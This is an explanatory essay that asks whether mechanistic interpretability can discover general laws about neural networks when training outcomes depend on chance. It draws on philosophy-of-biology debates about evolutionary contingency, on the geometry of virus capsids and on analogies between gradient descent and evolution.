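# Can interpretability find laws, if what neural networks learn is an accident of their training?

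## What is being asked, and what would count as a law?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the parts inside it and what they compute. They take one network, such as an image classifier or a language model, find a group of parts that does a recognisable job, and work out how the group does it. Most of their results are therefore about a particular part of a particular network. But chance plays a role in training, and a second training run might have produced different parts. Biologists face a similar difficulty because an organism's parts come from one evolutionary history, and philosophers have long argued about whether a science of things produced by such a history can have laws.

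Suppose a researcher finds a circuit, a small set of parts that work together, in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks, in effect, which other language models probably contain the same circuit and what would justify saying so. Nobody can inspect every network that someone might train, so any claim about models beyond GPT-2 is an extrapolation from a narrow sample. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of the field's work has used just three families of model (one for images, two for text), and they call it a "somewhat open question" how far the findings apply to others.

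### How a network comes to have parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input such as a photograph enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple further step (often replacing negative values with zero) and passes the outcome on. The units that hold these intermediate values are called neurons, and the values are called activations. Engineers choose the architecture, which is the arrangement of the layers, but they do not choose the weights.

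Training sets those. The weights start out as random numbers. The network processes a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss scores how wrong its outputs are. Calculus then gives the gradient, which tells for every weight how a small change would raise or lower the loss, and the training program moves all the weights a little way downhill. This is gradient descent, and one step of it fits on a line:

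θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, t is the step number, L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. The Pythia models, a family of openly published language models, went through 143,000 steps, each on a batch of 1,024 stretches of text. The rule has no term for grammar, wheels or dogs. Sharkey and colleagues write that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

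Chance enters training through the starting weights and the order of the data. A random seed, the number that starts off the computer's random-number generator, fixes both. To find out how much the seed matters, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, until each size had ten versions that differed only in their seeds. They worried that conclusions from a single run may mislead. For each run they also published 154 checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, so that others can see whether and when a part appeared. Trott concedes that for most models researchers have neither extra seeds nor checkpoints.

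Trott calls what a researcher studies a model instance, meaning one architecture trained from one set of starting weights on one dataset. Changing any of the three produces a different instance, and findings about the first may or may not apply to it.

### Features, circuits and three claims

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a group then at OpenAI. The group had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of image classifiers, mainly InceptionV1, and reported that most of what they found made sense. They described it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. In the simplest case, the direction is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of features, and the weights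 connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation.

Their car detector, a neuron in one of the later-middle layers of InceptionV1, shows both. Earlier layers already have features for wheels and car windows, and the weights leading into the car neuron make it respond when wheels appear at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. Anyone who knows what the earlier features are can see from the weights how the network detects cars. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs, rather than giving it a neuron of its own. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. Superposition is also the reason for defining a feature as a direction, because a researcher who went through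 that layer neuron by neuron would find cars mixed up with dogs.

The essay draws three claims from cases like this. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features themselves. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Universality is the historical source of the present question, although Olah and colleagues credit earlier work on "convergent learning" with the idea. They labelled all three claims speculative, and followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

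Olah and colleagues had much weaker evidence for universality than for their other claims. They gave seven separate arguments for the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which are neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle. In one, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand and got something that behaved much like the original. They called their evidence for universality "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design, along with a less obvious feature, a detector of places where fine texture on one side meets coarse texture on the other. Both are low-level features from early layers. They knew that a proper test would have to identify the same features over several layers of several models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Finding neurons whose activity rises and falls together would not be enough,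 because a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies would do that too.

In the essay, Olah and colleagues also suggested treating interpretability as a natural science, while other researchers wanted to judge it by benchmarks or by whether users found it helpful. They would study a network much as biologists study an organism, and make claims that an experiment can refute. Someone who understands a circuit, for example, should be able to predict what happens after an edit to its weights. They compared this work to cell biology, which began with drawings of things seen through a microscope. They also saw where the comparison might break down, and asked whether anyone would still study cells in general if every species had cells with completely different organelles and proteins.

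### What a law would have to do

In this report, a law is a generalisation that holds over a stated range of systems, including ones nobody has examined, and that can be used to predict what would happen if conditions changed. Being true without exception is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares two claims, that all gold spheres are less than a mile in diameter and that all uranium spheres are. Both are presumably true, but the first is true only by accident, since nothing prevents a larger gold sphere from existing, whereas that much uranium would blow itself apart long before the sphere reached that size. A law also does not have to hold everywhere. Galileo's law of free fall, which gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, is about bodies falling on Earth. Generalisations vary in stability, which is the range of conditions over which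 they hold.

"Every serious vision network that anyone has opened contains curve detectors" could be a law or an accident. It might be an accident, like the gold example, if curve detectors appear only because engineers train similar architectures on similar photographs. Or something about images and gradient descent might make curve detectors hard to avoid. Finding them in a fifth network of the same sort would hardly settle the matter. Changing the training data or the architecture, and predicting the result beforehand, would help more.

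A mechanism differs from a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects the most often cited definitions of a mechanism. In the plainest, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen define it as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. The car circuit easily fits this definition. Stuart Glennan's definition also requires the interactions between the parts to follow stable generalisations about what changes when something else does. The car circuit meets that requirement too, since strengthening the weights from the wheel feature should make the neuron respond more to wheels. So a good description of one network already supports claims about what would happen if conditions changed. That is half of what a law requires, but the description lacks the range of a law.

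Historical contingency, meaning that the outcome could have been otherwise, threatens the range. The term covers both chance, which is variation in outcome among runs that share the same starting conditions, and path dependence, which is dependence of the outcome on starting conditions or on earlier events. (Some biologists reserve "contingency" for path dependence alone.) Xie, Pu and colleagues (2021) re-ran the evolution of reconstructed ancient proteins in the laboratory. Their paper, *Contingency and chance erase necessity in the experimental evolution of ancestral proteins*, sets out which experiments can tell the two apart. A single run from a single starting point reveals neither. Several runs from one starting point can expose chance but not path dependence. One run from each of several starting points shows whether outcomes differ, but not why. Only repeated runs from each of several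 starting points separate chance from path dependence, and both from necessity, where the same outcome recurs whatever the start.

A circuit described in GPT-2 alone comes from the weakest of these designs. With networks, it is also not obvious what to count as the starting conditions. If they are the architecture, the dataset and the training settings, then two runs with different seeds share them, and any difference between the results is chance. If they also include the starting weights, the same difference looks like path dependence. Chance alone need not rule out laws. "Nine runs in ten produce this circuit" would be a law about frequencies if it held for networks not yet trained.

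### Describing one network or generalising over many

In an 1894 address at Strasbourg, the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband named the two aims at issue here. Nomothetic research looks for what is general and treats each case as an example of a type. Idiographic research tries to describe a single case in its individuality, as a historian of the Reformation does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Windelband*, he distinguished them by purpose, not subject matter, so the same object can be studied in both ways, and most sciences mix the two.

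Trott applies this distinction to interpretability. Suppose a researcher reports that two attention heads, head 1 of layer 3 and head 2 of layer 4, do a certain job in a language model. (Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones.) That may be a complete answer for an idiographic purpose, but it is nearly useless for a nomothetic one, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, and nothing makes even a retrained copy of the same model put the same function under the same number. Any generalisation has to be about something else, such as what the heads do, when they appear in training or how they connect to one another.

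Trott considers the objection that interpretability could be idiographic, studying particular cases rather than seeking general laws, and be no worse for it. He grants that the problem would then disappear, but reasonably replies that the field's stated aims are more general. Olah and colleagues wanted universal features, and Sharkey and colleagues ask what "new laws of nature governing the mechanisms of minds" the work might uncover. The practice is more modest than these aims, and the question of how far a finding generalizes can arise even within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task within a model and found that the circuits worked for each other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

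### Laws of what?

"Are there laws of neural networks?" is too coarse a question, because at least four different things might be lawful.

One is the training process, the path the weights take from their random start. The rule for each step is known because engineers wrote it, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that every weight, gradient and loss value along the way can be measured. The process is hard to understand because the rule's effects are so complex when an enormous number of weights interact over many thousands of steps on real data. A law here would be a claim about the path, for instance that a certain change in the training settings leaves it nearly the same.

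Aggregate quantities are another candidate. The main one is the loss, a single number that summarises the whole network's performance, somewhat as pressure summarises the motion of the molecules in a gas. Simon and colleagues expect their proposed science, learning mechanics, to deal mostly in such coarse statistics. They compare learning mechanics to physics. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology and describe it as still largely qualitative.

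Then there is the algorithm that a network learns and, separately, the exact parts that carry it out. For example, many language models can continue a repeated sequence by finding the earlier occurrence of the current word, seeing what came after it, and predicting that. Researchers call this algorithm induction. The parts are particular attention heads, typically one that attends to the preceding word and a second, in a later layer, that uses the result. Two models might both perform induction with heads in different layers. They might also reach the same loss while running different algorithms.

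Evidence about one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. A smooth, predictable loss curve would do little to show that all language models contain the same circuit, and finding that two networks are wired quite differently would not refute the claim that both have learned the same algorithm. As a result, arguments for and against laws in this area are quite often about different claims.

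Olah and colleagues had sketched three possible answers to the opening question by 2020. If universality holds in a strong form, interpretability could have laws about features and circuits, and researchers might fill in a "periodic table of visual features" once and then consult it for every new model. If universality is mostly false, interpretability would produce a catalogue. Researchers would describe a handful of models that matter to society and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year". In the cases in between, some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn others afresh for each model. The field would then have generalisations of limited range, holding perhaps for one architecture or one kind of training data, and much of the work would be finding out where each of them stops holding.

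Having only a catalogue, without laws, might not matter much if software could quickly find the circuits of any new model. Trott treats this as a serious objection to his own project. He replies that researchers would then have a vast number of descriptions and would still want a theory of what makes two models alike.

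## Does historical contingency rule out laws in biology?

The philosopher John Beatty (1995) argued in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that biology has no laws of its own. He began with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's comparison of evolution to a videotape that would end differently every time someone replayed it. Gould was thinking of particular outcomes, such as platypuses and human beings, and Beatty extended the idea to generalisations. If the things biologists generalise about could have turned out otherwise, the generalisations could have been false.

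Beatty's main example is Mendel's first rule, which textbooks often call a law. A sexually reproducing organism has two copies of most of its genes, and each sperm or egg cell receives one of the two. According to the rule, half of the organism's sex cells receive one copy and half receive the other. But the way sex cells are made depends on genes, and some genes bias the ratio. Mutation and natural selection can therefore make the 50:50 ratio more or less common, as they can with any other trait. The Hardy–Weinberg law, a central principle of evolutionary genetics, follows mathematically from Mendel's rule, so Beatty's point applies to it too.

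### The argument in steps

1. Every generalisation about living things is either mathematics, physics or chemistry (or follows from these together with some starting conditions), or else it is distinctively biological.
2. A distinctively biological generalisation describes an outcome of evolution. It holds as widely as it does because mutation, selection and similar processes made some trait common.
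3. Evolution can make that trait rare again, and it could have produced a different trait from the same starting point.
4. So nothing in nature makes a distinctively biological generalisation true. It is contingent.
5. A law has to be more than contingently true.
6. Therefore there are no distinctively biological laws.

The first premise still allows many laws that apply to living things, such as Newton's laws and the laws of probability. It also means that whether a claim belongs to biology can depend on its wording. The Krebs cycle, for example, is a loop of eight chemical reactions by which most organisms that use oxygen get energy from food. "With these substances, these enzymes and this temperature, these reactions occur" is a claim about chemistry, true or false regardless of evolution. "Organisms that use oxygen run these eight reactions" is a claim about biology, because it depends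 on the organisms having genes for the enzymes. This second claim also has exceptions, since some species take a shortcut that skips two of the steps.

The third premise combines two kinds of contingency. In what Beatty calls the weaker sense, a trait may decline when the conditions that made it common change. In the stronger sense, evolution can lead to different outcomes from the same starting point even under the same selection pressures. One reason is that mutations do not occur in proportion to their usefulness. Another is functional equivalence, meaning that the same problem often has several quite different solutions. Darwin's study of orchids illustrates both reasons. He believed that the orchids descended from a single species, all needed insects to cross-fertilise them, and at first had much the same insects available. All the species achieved cross-fertilisation, but the part of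 the flower that became a lure or a trap differed between species.

### Adding conditions to save the law

Philosophers who wanted to keep biological laws replied that an exception need not make a law false. A parachutist does not refute the law of free fall, because that law applies only when gravity is the sole force. Organisms with biased sex cells may likewise fall outside Mendel's rule. Beatty answers that biologists normally state the rule for sexual organisms, which includes these. Excluding them requires an added condition, and Beatty considers two ways to add one.

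One way to deal with exceptions to a biological rule is to add the circumstances in which natural selection would favour the trait. Bergmann's rule, for example, holds that within a species of warm-blooded animal, the races in colder climates tend to be larger. The usual explanation is that a larger body has less surface for its size and so loses heat more slowly. But thicker fur and burrowing also save heat. Because these alternatives can serve the same function as a larger body, the rule has exceptions even when it specifies the selection pressure.

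The other way is to add the genes themselves to the condition, so the claim becomes that any organism with these genes, in this environment, will have this trait. Such a claim could be a law, but it is hard to state, because what a gene does depends on other genes, which also evolve. To rule out exceptions, the claim has to spell out the whole chain of reactions from DNA to trait, and Beatty sees no reason to call such a claim biology rather than chemistry.

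Sober (1997), in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*, made a more general proposal. Let [if P then Q] be a regularity that evolution produced, and let I be the historical conditions that led to it. For Mendel's rule, P is being a sexual organism, Q is making sex cells in a 50:50 ratio, and I covers such things as which variants existed in the ancestral populations and how fit each one was. Beatty has shown that [if P then Q] depends on I. There is, however, a second generalisation:

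(L) If I obtains at one time, then [if P then Q] will hold thereafter.

The first rule's dependence on I does not show that L depends on anything. Sober adds that Beatty seems to need something like L, because he holds that evolution caused the 50:50 ratio, and scientists expect a general connection wherever one event causes another. L could also be a claim about probabilities. (The word "thereafter" is too strong as it stands. If conditions can change later and undo the ratio, I has to rule out those changes as well.)

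Like Beatty, Sober does not believe that there are empirical laws of evolution. But he thinks that a mathematical truth can be a law, and his example is a theorem of the geneticist Ronald Fisher. According to the theorem, fitness in certain kinds of population increases at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that comes from genes whose effects add up. The theorem is provable once its assumptions are stated in full. Biologists can still use it to predict how such a population will change, much as physicists use Newton's laws to predict how a particle will move. Beatty would classify it as mathematics under his first premise, so this part of the disagreement is mostly about the word "law".

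A bigger problem is that L is too easy to construct. Even the accidental truth about gold spheres can be made into a law. Let I describe where all the gold in the universe is and everything that will ever happen to it. Then "If I, then no gold sphere is a mile across" cannot be false. The same method would turn any regularity in biology into a law, however accidental, and erase the contrast between laws and accidents. I think Sober's best reply is to limit what may go into I. The conditions should be few, and general enough to cover cases other than the one they were written for. A conditional that needs the entire history of one lineage applies only to that lineage. With this limit, how much the if-clause has to contain matters more than whether a conditional law exists, because one always does.

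### Laws by degrees

Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. She objects that Sober's single letter I hides what is special about biology. Mendel's ratio depends on many conditions that are liable to change, and a tiny difference in them could lead to a very different result. She then points out that laws of physics have conditions too. Fourier's law, which describes how heat flows through a material, presupposes that the universe has not yet reached a uniform temperature. That condition has held since the first minutes after the Big Bang and is extremely unlikely to lapse soon, so nobody mentions it.

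If Mitchell is right, contingency does not separate biology from physics, and physics also fails to meet the standard set by premise 5. She would rank generalisations on scales, including the stability of the conditions they depend on and the strength of the connection they describe. Strength runs from a low probability to full determination, and from several possible outcomes to only one. She calls her approach pragmatic because it starts from what scientists use laws for, which is to know what to expect and where. The textbook chapter *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models* takes a similar view of Mendel's rule, answering "a bit of both" when it asks whether the rule is a law or an accident.

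Raerinne (2013), in *Stability and lawlikeness*, raises two difficulties for the view that stability makes a regularity a law. The first is that a regularity can be very stable and explain nothing. Barometer readings are correlated with storms under a wide range of conditions, but only because changes in air pressure cause both, and moving the needle doesn't bring on a storm. This is a good objection to treating stability as the whole of lawfulness, because a law must also say correctly what would happen if somebody intervened.

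Second, "stability" can mean several things. Raerinne lists seven, two of which matter most for Beatty's argument. Constancy means that a regularity stays the same when background conditions change. Trajectory stability means that a system reaches the same or a similar end from different starting conditions. A system can be stable in one respect and not in another. In one experiment, ecologists removed the animals from several small islands and watched others recolonise them. The number of species returned to a level that depended on the island's size and its distance from the source of new arrivals, but the mix of species did not return to what it had been, at least in the first years.

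Raerinne argues that biological regularities score low or moderate on both trajectory stability and constancy. His case on trajectory stability is less convincing. He reasons that warm-bloodedness arose as an adaptation to a fluctuating climate, so if the climate had been constant, there might have been no warm-blooded animals and no Bergmann's rule. But a world without warm-blooded animals would contain no exceptions to the rule, because the rule would have nothing to apply to. Failures of constancy are more damaging, since they involve actual warm-blooded animals in cold places that stay small and grow thick fur. Trajectory stability also differs from Beatty's stronger sense of contingency. Raerinne's term concerns different starting conditions, and so path dependence. Beatty claims that the same start can lead to different outcomes, and one of his two sources for this, random mutation,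 is a matter of chance.

In *Does Biology Have Laws?*, Brandon (1997) keeps the strict meaning of "law" and argues that biology does well enough without laws. He describes a field of plants where, for three years, the environment varies in a way that favours sexual over asexual reproduction. If the pattern has held for a hundred generations, it explains why these plants mostly produce seeds sexually. It also supports the claim that a plant that made all its seeds asexually would have done worse. But a biologist can infer very little from it about the next field. Brandon calls this a contingent regularity. It has some necessity and some explanatory power within a limited range, which biologists can only determine empirically.

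Brandon thinks even the most general regularities in biology are like this. Almost all life on Earth shares one genetic code, the scheme by which cells translate DNA into protein. The code probably became fixed early, and changing it now would disrupt a great many proteins at once. Francis Crick called it a frozen accident. The code is very stable on Earth, but Brandon thinks it would be foolhardy to expect life on Mars to use the same one unless that life shared an origin with ours. Mitchell would say the code is fairly lawlike and Brandon would say it is not a law, but I cannot find any fact about the code on which they disagree.

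Beatty also drew on the way biologists argue, a topic he returned to in *Why Do Biologists Argue Like They Do?* (1997). They often dispute how much of a domain a theory covers, rather than whether it is the one true theory. For example, biologists first thought that an early account of how bacteria switch genes on and off held for all organisms, but they later had to add several other mechanisms. Kovaka and Novick (2024), in *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge*, observe that such disputes rarely reach a definite end. Beatty takes them as a sign that biology lacks laws. This is weak evidence because, as Sober replies, physics has laws even though physicists also have to ask how much air resistance matters to a falling feather and how much to a bowling ball. Mitchell separates two situations that Beatty's argument treats as one. Several causes may combine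 in every case, as with the feather, or different cases may have different mechanisms, as with gene regulation. Only the second limits how widely a description of one mechanism applies.

A more recent reply, *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them* (Creath, 2023), accepts almost everything about replaying the tape but argues that Darwin's theory needs at least two statistical laws. The first is that heritable features have a nonzero probability of varying in any reproductive event. The second is that the probability of a major variation that can still reproduce is far less than one. New species could not arise without the first law, and no species would last without the second. These laws are compatible with contingency, since they are the reason a replay of evolution would almost certainly come out differently.

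This shows that outcomes can be contingent while the process that produces them is lawful. The two laws are very weak, however, because "more than zero" and "much less than one" rule out very little and don't predict which traits will evolve. It is also doubtful that they are exceptions to Beatty's argument. Some copying errors are probably unavoidable for chemical reasons, which would make the first law a law of chemistry. The second depends on copying machinery that evolved, as the 50:50 ratio did.

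### A counterexample from virus shells

*Laws of biological design* (2010) proposes a law that is much more specific. Many viruses carry their genetic material inside a roughly spherical shell, called a capsid, made up of many copies of a protein. In 1962 Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug worked out how many copies such a shell can have:

number of proteins = 60T, where T = h² + hk + k²

Here h and k are whole numbers, and either can be zero. The rule comes from geometry. The shell can be modeled as a closed surface of pentagons and hexagons, with three tiles meeting at each corner. Each pentagon stands for a cluster of five proteins and each hexagon for a cluster of six. By Euler's theorem, corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for any such surface. With p pentagons and x hexagons, the surface has p + x faces. It has (5p + 6x)/2 edges, because two tiles share each edge, and (5p + 6x)/3 corners,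 because three tiles share each corner. When these are put into the theorem, the x terms cancel, leaving p/6 = 2. So p = 12, and a shell of any size has exactly twelve pentagons.

The number of hexagons depends on how far apart the pentagons are. The path from one pentagon to the next runs h tiles in a straight line, turns by 60 degrees and runs k tiles more. T is the square of the direct distance between the two pentagons, measured in tiles. A shell with the symmetry of an icosahedron (a solid with twenty identical triangular faces) has 10(T − 1) hexagons, so its protein count is 5 × 12 + 6 × 10(T − 1) = 60T.

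| h, k | T | Pentagons | Hexagons | Proteins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 60 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 12 | 20 | 180 |
| 2, 0 | 4 | 12 | 30 | 240 |
| 2, 1 | 7 | 12 | 60 | 420 |

No choice of h and k gives T = 2, 5 or 6, so there should be no shells of 120, 300 or 360 proteins. *Laws of biological design* defends this restriction as a distinctively biological law that holds even if spherical viruses exist only by an accident of evolution.

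For several decades virologists thought the 60T rule had no exceptions, until better imaging revealed some. Papillomaviruses and polyomaviruses have shells of 360 proteins, arranged in 72 clusters (Twarock 2020, *Mathematical Virology*). A T = 7 shell also has 72 clusters, but in these viruses every cluster has five proteins. Caspar and Klug had assumed that proteins have similar surroundings throughout the shell, whereas in these viruses some proteins link in pairs and others in threes. Twarock found a different tiling that fits them. Twarock and Luque later derived the 60T rule as a special case of a wider geometric scheme (2019, *Structural puzzles in virology solved with an overarching icosahedral design principle*).

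The virus rule can be read as either of two claims, and neither is a counterexample to Beatty's thesis. The first, that a closed shell of this design has 60T proteins, is a theorem of geometry. No virus could violate it, and Beatty's first premise already allows for it. The second, that spherical viruses have shells of this design, is a biological claim about what evolution produced. It is false, and Beatty's third premise leads one to expect exceptions to it.

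The rule does show how much biologists can learn about contingent things from a mathematical constraint. Gould accepted that laws of nature set the channels in which organisms evolve, but thought the channels were very broad compared with the details that interest us. Here the channel is narrow. If evolution were replayed, it might not produce viruses with shells of this design, but any such shell it did produce would never have 120 proteins. The rule is also a conditional law of the kind Sober wanted, and it isn't trivial, because its if-clause is short, it covers a great many viruses with separate histories, and a researcher can check whether a virus meets the condition without first counting the proteins.

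### The same argument about networks

Beatty's argument needs few changes to apply to the features and circuits of trained networks:

1. Every generalisation about trained networks is either mathematics (or follows from mathematics together with some starting conditions), or else it is distinctively about the mechanisms that networks learn.
2. A generalisation about learned mechanisms describes an outcome of training. It holds as widely as it does because training made some feature or circuit common.
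3. Other data, architectures or settings could make that mechanism rare, and the same set-up with another random seed could have produced a different mechanism that works as well.
4. So nothing makes such a generalisation true. It is contingent.
5. A law has to be more than contingently true.
6. Therefore there are no laws about the mechanisms that networks learn.

For neural networks, mathematics (especially linear algebra, calculus and probability) takes the place of physics and chemistry in the first premise. A layer of n neurons has room for at most n directions at right angles to one another, so a network that represents more than n features there must let some of them overlap, however it is trained. As with the Krebs cycle, whether a claim depends on training can depend on its wording. A network with the two attention heads that perform induction will continue a repeated sequence. This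 follows from what the heads compute and would be true even if no network had learned to do it, but whether language models contain such a pair of heads depends on training.

The phrase "starting conditions" is more of a problem for neural networks than for biology. If the hardware does its sums in the same order each time, then the code, the data and the random seed together fix every weight in the finished network. If the seed counts as a starting condition, every fact about the network can be derived from the starting conditions, and the second half of the premise applies to nothing. Including the seed also takes the objection to Sober to its extreme. The statement "With this code, this data and seed 7, the second head in layer 4 continues repeated sequences" has no exceptions, but it gives no information about seed 8. The seed therefore has to stay out of the if-clause for the argument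 to be worth having.

The second premise is mostly right, but some regularities in networks come from design rather than training. In many image classifiers, engineers make the network apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so a curve detector that works in one corner works in all of them, however the network is trained. Regularities of this kind hold for as long as engineers keep designing networks this way.

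Premise 3 is the one that retraining can test, and its two halves need different experiments. To test for the weaker kind of contingency, researchers would change the data or the architecture and see whether the mechanism still forms. Some change will surely eliminate almost any mechanism, so it is more useful to measure how large that change must be. To test for the stronger kind, they would retrain with only the seed changed and compare mechanisms among runs that perform equally well. Biologists can do this only on a small scale, as Xie and colleagues did with their ancient proteins, but it is routine with networks for anyone who can pay for the computing.

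If changing the seed produces even one pair of runs that reach the same performance by different mechanisms, the set-up does not determine the mechanism. Matching runs are harder to interpret. If a mechanism formed in three quarters of all possible runs, then ten runs, the number that van der Wal and colleagues trained for each model size, would all contain it about one time in eighteen. Ten matching runs are therefore good evidence that a mechanism is common, but fairly poor evidence that it is inevitable. Comparing only performance could also miss differences between runs, because the seed might alter the circuits and leave the performance unchanged, much as the islands regained their number of species with different species.

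Premise 5 is about what to call a law, so no experiment bears on it. If a law must hold whatever the set-up, the weaker kind of contingency rules out laws about learned mechanisms, but it also rules out Fourier's law. If a law need only hold over a stated range, the weaker kind just limits that range. Under the stronger kind, even networks within the range can differ, so the only possible laws are about how often networks learn each mechanism.

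Brandon quotes a puzzle from John Stuart Mill about when we can generalise. A chemist who measures the properties of one sample of a new substance can safely generalise to all of it, but no number of black crows can prove that every crow is black. Mill thought we can learn only from experience which kinds of thing are like the substance and which are like the crows. For most circuits, interpretability researchers do not yet have that experience from studying one model, and retraining is one of the few ways to get it.

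## How closely does training a network resemble evolution?

Beatty argued that biology has no laws of its own because evolution could have turned out otherwise. How far his argument applies to networks depends partly on how closely training resembles evolution. Chris Olah, first author of *Zoom In*, collected the similarities in a blog post, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021). He called the post a rough note and warned that he might not stand by it after more thought.

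### Olah's analogies

In his broadest analogy, Olah compares a trained network to an unfamiliar kind of organism and interpretability researchers to its first anatomists. He sees structure at several scales in networks, as anatomists did in organisms. The weights in later layers form distinctive patterns, which he likens to tissues. He compares parts that specialise in one kind of task to brain regions or organs, and features and circuits, which are small and numerous, to tiny veins. Comparing several networks corresponds to comparative anatomy, and following a single network through training corresponds to studying an organism's development.

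Other analogies concern genes. Cells switch genes on and off with proteins called transcription factors. Some of these proteins control the genes for other transcription factors, so a cell contains a network of genes that activate and repress one another, much as neurons excite and inhibit one another. Biologists look for motifs, or small recurring patterns of connection, in such networks, and Olah reports motifs in image classifiers too. In one, several neurons detect the same shape at different angles, so a researcher who understands one neuron understands the rest. Olah says this can simplify circuits in the early layers as much as fiftyfold. He also compares neurons that do several unrelated things, like the dog neurons that help represent cars, with genes that have several unrelated effects.

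The analogy with most bearing on laws is between universality and convergent evolution. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently, and separately trained networks form some of the same features. But Olah cautions that popular examples of convergent evolution, such as flight and echolocation, are capabilities, and it is unsurprising that two image classifiers can both recognise dogs. A feature is internal, so finding it in two networks is more like finding that two species independently came to use the same chemical. A shared circuit is a narrower convergence still, because the two networks have to compute the feature in the same way. Olah thinks the closest biological equivalent is the same mutation arising several times. If he is right, convergence in genes is better evidence about whether circuits are universal than convergence in wings or eyes.

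The analogies compare a network to an organism, a brain and a network of genes, so they don't combine into a single comparison. Olah compares training to evolution when he discusses convergence and to the growth of an embryo when he discusses anatomy, and these two comparisons suggest different answers about laws. Embryos with the same genes usually develop much the same organs. If the code and the data correspond to the genes, training might be about as repeatable, though no analogy can settle whether it is.

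### Following a slope, without a population

Mutations arise whether or not they are useful, and natural selection makes some of them common because their carriers leave more offspring. Gradient descent instead calculates which changes would help and makes them in a single network, which has no offspring.

Part of this difference disappears on closer inspection. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) analyses a very simple kind of evolution in a single network. At each step, a program mutates the network by adding to each weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². If the loss L does not rise, the program keeps the mutation. If the loss rises by ΔL, the program keeps the mutation with probability e^(−βΔL), so a larger β makes it less likely to keep a harmful mutation. Otherwise it restores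 the old weights.

For tiny mutations, the average result is not hard to derive. Call the mutation ε. It changes the loss by about ε·∇L, so the program rejects an uphill mutation with a probability of about β(ε·∇L). Without any rejections, the mutations would cancel out on average, since each is as likely as its opposite. The average movement of the weights θ therefore comes entirely from the missing uphill mutations. Half of all mutations go uphill, which supplies a factor of one half:

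average change in θ = −(βσ²/2)∇L(θ)

This is the rule for gradient descent, with a step size η of βσ²/2, although the program never calculates a gradient. Individual runs jitter randomly around the average path. Whitelam and colleagues point out that the result does not extend to schemes in which networks in a population influence one another or the architecture mutates. Populations therefore distinguish evolution from training more than blind mutation does.

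Laws are probably easier to find for network training than for evolution because training has no population. In a population, a useful mutation can vanish because its few carriers happen to die, and its fate can depend on which other useful mutations are spreading at the time. Gradient descent has no such chance events once the seed is fixed. It is still path dependent, because each step moves a short way downhill from the current weights without comparing distant alternatives. The starting weights may therefore decide which solution it reaches.

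Something like selection may also happen inside a single network. Olah suggests, with low confidence, that many neurons sometimes start out detecting similar things, until one detects them best and the others shift to different tasks. Similarly, if two circuits supply overlapping information and one is better, training gradually stops strengthening the other. A small early advantage could then determine which circuit survives, which would make laws about circuits harder to find.

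The loss makes conditional laws of the kind Sober wanted easier to state for networks than for organisms. Such a law needs a short if-clause, and for a network that clause can name the loss, the data and the architecture. Engineers write down the loss, and it usually stays the same throughout a run, whereas what an organism has to be good at is not written down and changes as its predators and competitors evolve.

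### Reading every weight and running it again

Olah counts access to all the weights as a major advantage of interpretability over neuroscience. Researchers can also read the weights at any checkpoint they saved, whereas biologists usually have to infer what an ancestor was like. Xie and colleagues inferred ancient proteins from the sequences of living species. For one of the ancestors they used as starting points, the average probability of having the right amino acid at a given position was 0.73. They also built versions from the next most likely amino acids, and most of these worked in much the same way. Naomi Saphra, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that interpretability should make more use of the record of training that checkpoints provide.

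Complete access to a network makes laws easier to find, but by less than one might hope. The weights don't directly show what the network's parts are, and two networks with very different weights may compute the same thing. Researchers therefore need a way to decide when two circuits are the same before they can count how often a circuit recurs.

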